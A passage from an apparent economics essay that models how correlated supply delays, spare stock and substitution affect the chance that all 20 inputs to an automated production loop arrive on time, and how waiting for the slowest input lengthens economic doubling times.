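| Perfect substitutes for 17 inputs, only one source for the other three | 51% |

Correlation makes complete success more likely because export bans, credit crises and shortages of electricians delay many inputs at the same time, leaving more of the good periods free of delays. In the second row, each input is still 80 percent reliable on average, but the chance of complete success is more than 15 times as high as with independent delays. Bad periods are worse, though, with seven inputs late on average. Correlation also makes backups less useful, since two suppliers who buy from the same refinery are likely to run late together.

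Spare stock works well against short delays. A company that keeps three months of bearings can keep running if a shipment is six weeks late. But spare stock works badly for a fast-growing loop, because stock that covers three months of production today covers only six weeks once production has doubled. Hardly anyone keeps a spare of very expensive equipment such as EUV machines.

Substitution can help more, but only for some inputs. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and a data centre can use several small engines if it can't get a large turbine, but nothing currently replaces an EUV machine for making the most advanced chips. As the last two rows show, even if 17 of the 20 inputs never caused trouble, the three without substitutes would leave the chance of success at about one in two.

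Economists call an input a weak link if it limits output however plentiful the other inputs are. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that weak links limit the explosive growth that automation might otherwise cause. Their argument concerns tasks that improve slowly rather than shipments that arrive late, but in both cases the effect depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Binder's equation allows no substitution between inputs, which makes it pessimistic in one respect, but it also groups many products into each industry, which hides the weak links within industries.

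A project can miss a deadline without failing. A robot factory that is short of one kind of reducer might make a simpler robot, or run at half speed for a few months. To include such delays in a growth forecast, a forecaster needs to know how late the last input will be as well as how often something is late.

Suppose that each of the 20 inputs has the same 80 percent chance of arriving in six months, and otherwise takes 12. The average input takes just over seven months, but the plant has to wait for the slowest, which takes 12 months in 99 cases out of 100. If a forecaster puts the seven-month average into the lag formula, with a g0 of 0.79, the economy doubles every 1.2 years. With the full 12 months, it doubles every 1.4 years. Waiting for the slowest input adds a little over two months to each doubling in steady growth, but nearly five months to the opening of the first plant, before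 growth begins.
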